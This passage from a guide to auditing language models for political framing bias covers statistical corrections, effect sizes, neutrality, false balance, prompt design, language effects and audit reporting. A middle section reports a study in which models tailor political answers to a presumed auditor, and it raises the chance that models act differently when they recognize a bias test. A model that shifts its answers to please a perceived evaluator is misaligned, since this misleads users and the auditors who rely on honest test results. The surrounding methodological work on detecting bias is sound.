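An audit of six models on five pairs of actors makes 30 comparisons. Even if no model is biased, one or two of the 30 will probably have a *p*-value below 0.05. Holm's correction multiplies the smallest *p*-value by 30, the next by 29 and so on, then raises any result that is lower than the one before it to match. If the 0.008 from the simple test were the smallest, it would become 0.24. The less strict Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, which suits a first screening.

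Either correction has to cover every comparison the auditor made, including unreported ones. Chandrahas reanalyzed a published ranking of nine models on a knowledge test of 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighboring models were not significant.

Auditors who compare several models on the same events can also fit one statistical model to all the results, with a separate baseline for each event. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) warns that the standard version of this statistical model assumes a single level of variation between clusters and may fit poorly when some clusters are much more repetitive than others. The 30 events above are uneven in this way, because five of them contain most of the one-sided deletions.

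Very large audits have the opposite problem, because almost any difference becomes statistically significant. Elbouanani and colleagues collected 1.9 billion data points. They found more bias in newer Qwen models than in older ones of the same size (*p* < 0.01), but the difference was only about a twentieth of a standard deviation (d = 0.054). The gap between Western countries and the Global South also had *p* < 0.01, but it was 36 times as large (d = 1.94). Effect sizes also need a baseline, which Abboud and colleagues got by rewording prompts without swapping the countries.

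Large differences can also cancel out in an average, as the study of job applicants' names found, so an audit should report the most extreme events as well. In the constructed example, the auditor should closely read the outputs for the three events that each have eight one-sided deletions. If all three events are air strikes, the model may be biased in Army A's favor in stories about air strikes. But an auditor who looks for a common feature among extreme events will usually find one, and should therefore test the idea on new air strikes before reporting it.

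### Does a fair audit need a neutral point?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no output can be neutral, because moderate views are also a political position and declining to take a side tends to help whoever is stronger. They also argue that no one can fully verify neutrality, because an answer's consequences are uncertain and its maker's intentions are hidden. If they are right, an auditor who calls a summary biased may simply prefer a different bias.

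The same paper offers a reply, which it takes from the philosopher Joseph Raz: neutrality can be a matter of degree. It lists eight ways to approximate it, from refusing to answer to offering the public a range of models with different leanings. The closest to a paired test is "uniform neutrality":

$$M(x \mid K) \approx M(x \mid L)$$

Here a model should answer a request in about the same way under two sets of background information. Testing this condition doesn't require a neutral point. For example, a paired test can show that a model names one army's killings more often than the other's without establishing how often a neutral account would name them. Fidelity doesn't require a neutral point either, because it is measured against the source, even when the source is slanted.

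The objection still has some force, because somebody has to decide which actors are comparable and which acts to count. Equal treatment can also have unequal effects. If Army A commits 90 killings, Army B commits 10, and a model omits the agent for 20% of each army's killings, it hides Army A's responsibility for 18 killings and Army B's for two. An auditor should therefore report counts as well as rates. According to *Embracing Contradiction* (2025), the philosopher John Rawls held that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect can't all be achieved at once, and that neutrality of effect is impossible. An audit of outputs tests neutrality of procedure. It can't reveal anyone's aims, and measuring effects on readers requires an experiment.

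#### Symmetry and false balance

Fisher and colleagues also warn of "both-sidesism", in which a model presents a weak position as if it were as credible as a strong one. Suppose Army A's own video shows its soldiers shelling a clinic, while the only evidence that Army B carried out a different attack is an anonymous post. "Army A shelled the clinic" and "an anonymous post accused Army B" are both accurate, and a model trained to word them alike would have to understate the first or overstate the second. Equal treatment means applying the same rule to evidence of the same strength. When the evidence in a pair differs in strength, a difference in wording is only weak evidence of bias.

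Large tests of even-handedness rarely control for one side having better evidence. *Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026) used a model judge to compare 12,318 pairs of texts, one arguing for a position and one against it. The judge rated 14.5% of pairs as uneven, and the worst topics were gender, immigration and climate change. In the uneven pairs, it favored the supporting text 11.5 times as often as the opposing one. On climate change, the supporting text defended environmental policies, and a writer may have better evidence for that side. The test cannot separate that explanation from a political preference.

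### Effects of test design

Four studies from 2026 found that political bias scores depend heavily on how researchers ask their questions. The studies measured opinions and stances, so their figures do not apply to agent deletion, but their tests share many features with framing audits.

*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Chatterjee, 2026) gave eight Gemma and Qwen models the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire that places people on a left–right and a libertarian–authoritarian axis. The study sampled 300 combinations of features such as instructions, answer format and the order of options. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but the wording of the instructions, the language and the answer format significantly changed their positions.

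A model's answers also depend on who appears to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 answers from six leading models. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70% to 77% of 500 survey questions that divide American voters. That share fell to between 14% and 43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican", and rose to between 85% and 93% when it began "As a progressive Democrat".

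Törnberg and Schimmel describe the rightward shift as eight times the leftward one, based on the distance between distributions of answers. The contrast is smaller when measured in shares of questions, at 28 to 62 points rightward and 10 to 17 points leftward, and the leftward shift had less room to grow. When asked who was probably putting the question, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. In 75% of cases, they answered that this person wanted the response Democrats prefer. The ordinary lean is therefore real, but part of it may come from answers being tailored to a presumed auditor.

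Paired prompts offer some protection, because both versions appear to come from the same person. But a model that recognizes a bias test might be more careful with both. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) found that fill-in-the-blank prompts are easy to recognize. Three people ranked 120 sets of prompts by how likely a real user was to have typed them. Real prompts had an average rank of 1.25, prompts written by a language model 1.26, and templates came last at 1.53. People agreed with one another on the ranking far less than model raters did. The study did not test whether recognizing a template changes a model's answers, but templates did give different estimates of a model's stance, especially when the user was supposed to be neutral. An auditor can take a realistic request and change only the actor's name, which keeps the comparison exact without making the prompt look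 like a template.

Turning off a model's randomness makes a test easier to repeat, but it can distort the result, and Miller advises against it if the aim is just to reduce noise. Suppose the next word decides whether a sentence names the agent, and the model omits the agent 55% of the time for Army A and 45% for Army B. With randomness off, the model always picks the likelier word, so the 10-point gap becomes 100 points. If the omission rates were 10% and 40%, the gap would disappear, because the model would name the agent every time for both armies.

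#### Prompt language

Amayuelas and colleagues compared 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten in response to neutral requests. The researchers trained a classifier to separate the first two groups, then used it to place the neutral passages on a scale between them. Language explained 62% of the systematic variation in their placement, and the choice of model explained 12%. Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic, so no single correction per language would remove it.

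However, the systematic part was only 12% of all variation, so language accounted for about 7% of the total. The other 88% of the variation was between passages on the same topic from the same model in the same language, each written from a differently worded prompt. Some of the language effect may also come from the translation. Swapping near-synonyms within a language, such as "about" and "regarding", moved the result by 0.163 units, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model.

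Elbouanani and colleagues found a simpler pattern in English, Russian and Chinese. Bias was more than twice as large in English as in the other two languages, but its direction stayed the same, and Russia and China scored worse in their own languages than in English. The two studies can both be right, because one measured how models label fixed sentences and the other measured how they write freely. Auditing written summaries is closer to measuring free writing, and auditors should not assume that a result in English holds in other languages. Some differences between languages may also be legitimate, because each language has its own conventions for naming actors. It is safer to compare actors within one language and repeat the comparison for every language in which people will use the model.

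### What an audit report should state

Readers can check a finding of bias only if the report includes:

- the standard, why it suits the task, and the smallest difference that would matter, all fixed before the test
- the model's version, the dates, the settings, and the full prompts in every language
- the number of events beside the number of outputs, and how the auditor matched the actors and the evidence
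- for each actor, the counts of agents named, deleted and wrongly named, with refusals listed separately
- the size of the difference, with an interval that allows for repeated events
- every comparison the auditor made, and the correction for making so many
- agreement between coders on each label, and whether another judge changes the result
- the most extreme pairs in full, next to their sources

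The wording of the conclusion should match the evidence. For the constructed example, it could read: "In 300 pairs of summaries about 30 events, the model omitted only Army A's role in 14% of pairs and only Army B's in 7%. The difference is 7 points, with a 95% interval from −4 to 18. Five events account for 36 of the 63 one-sided omissions. We cannot tell from these data whether the model favors Army A."
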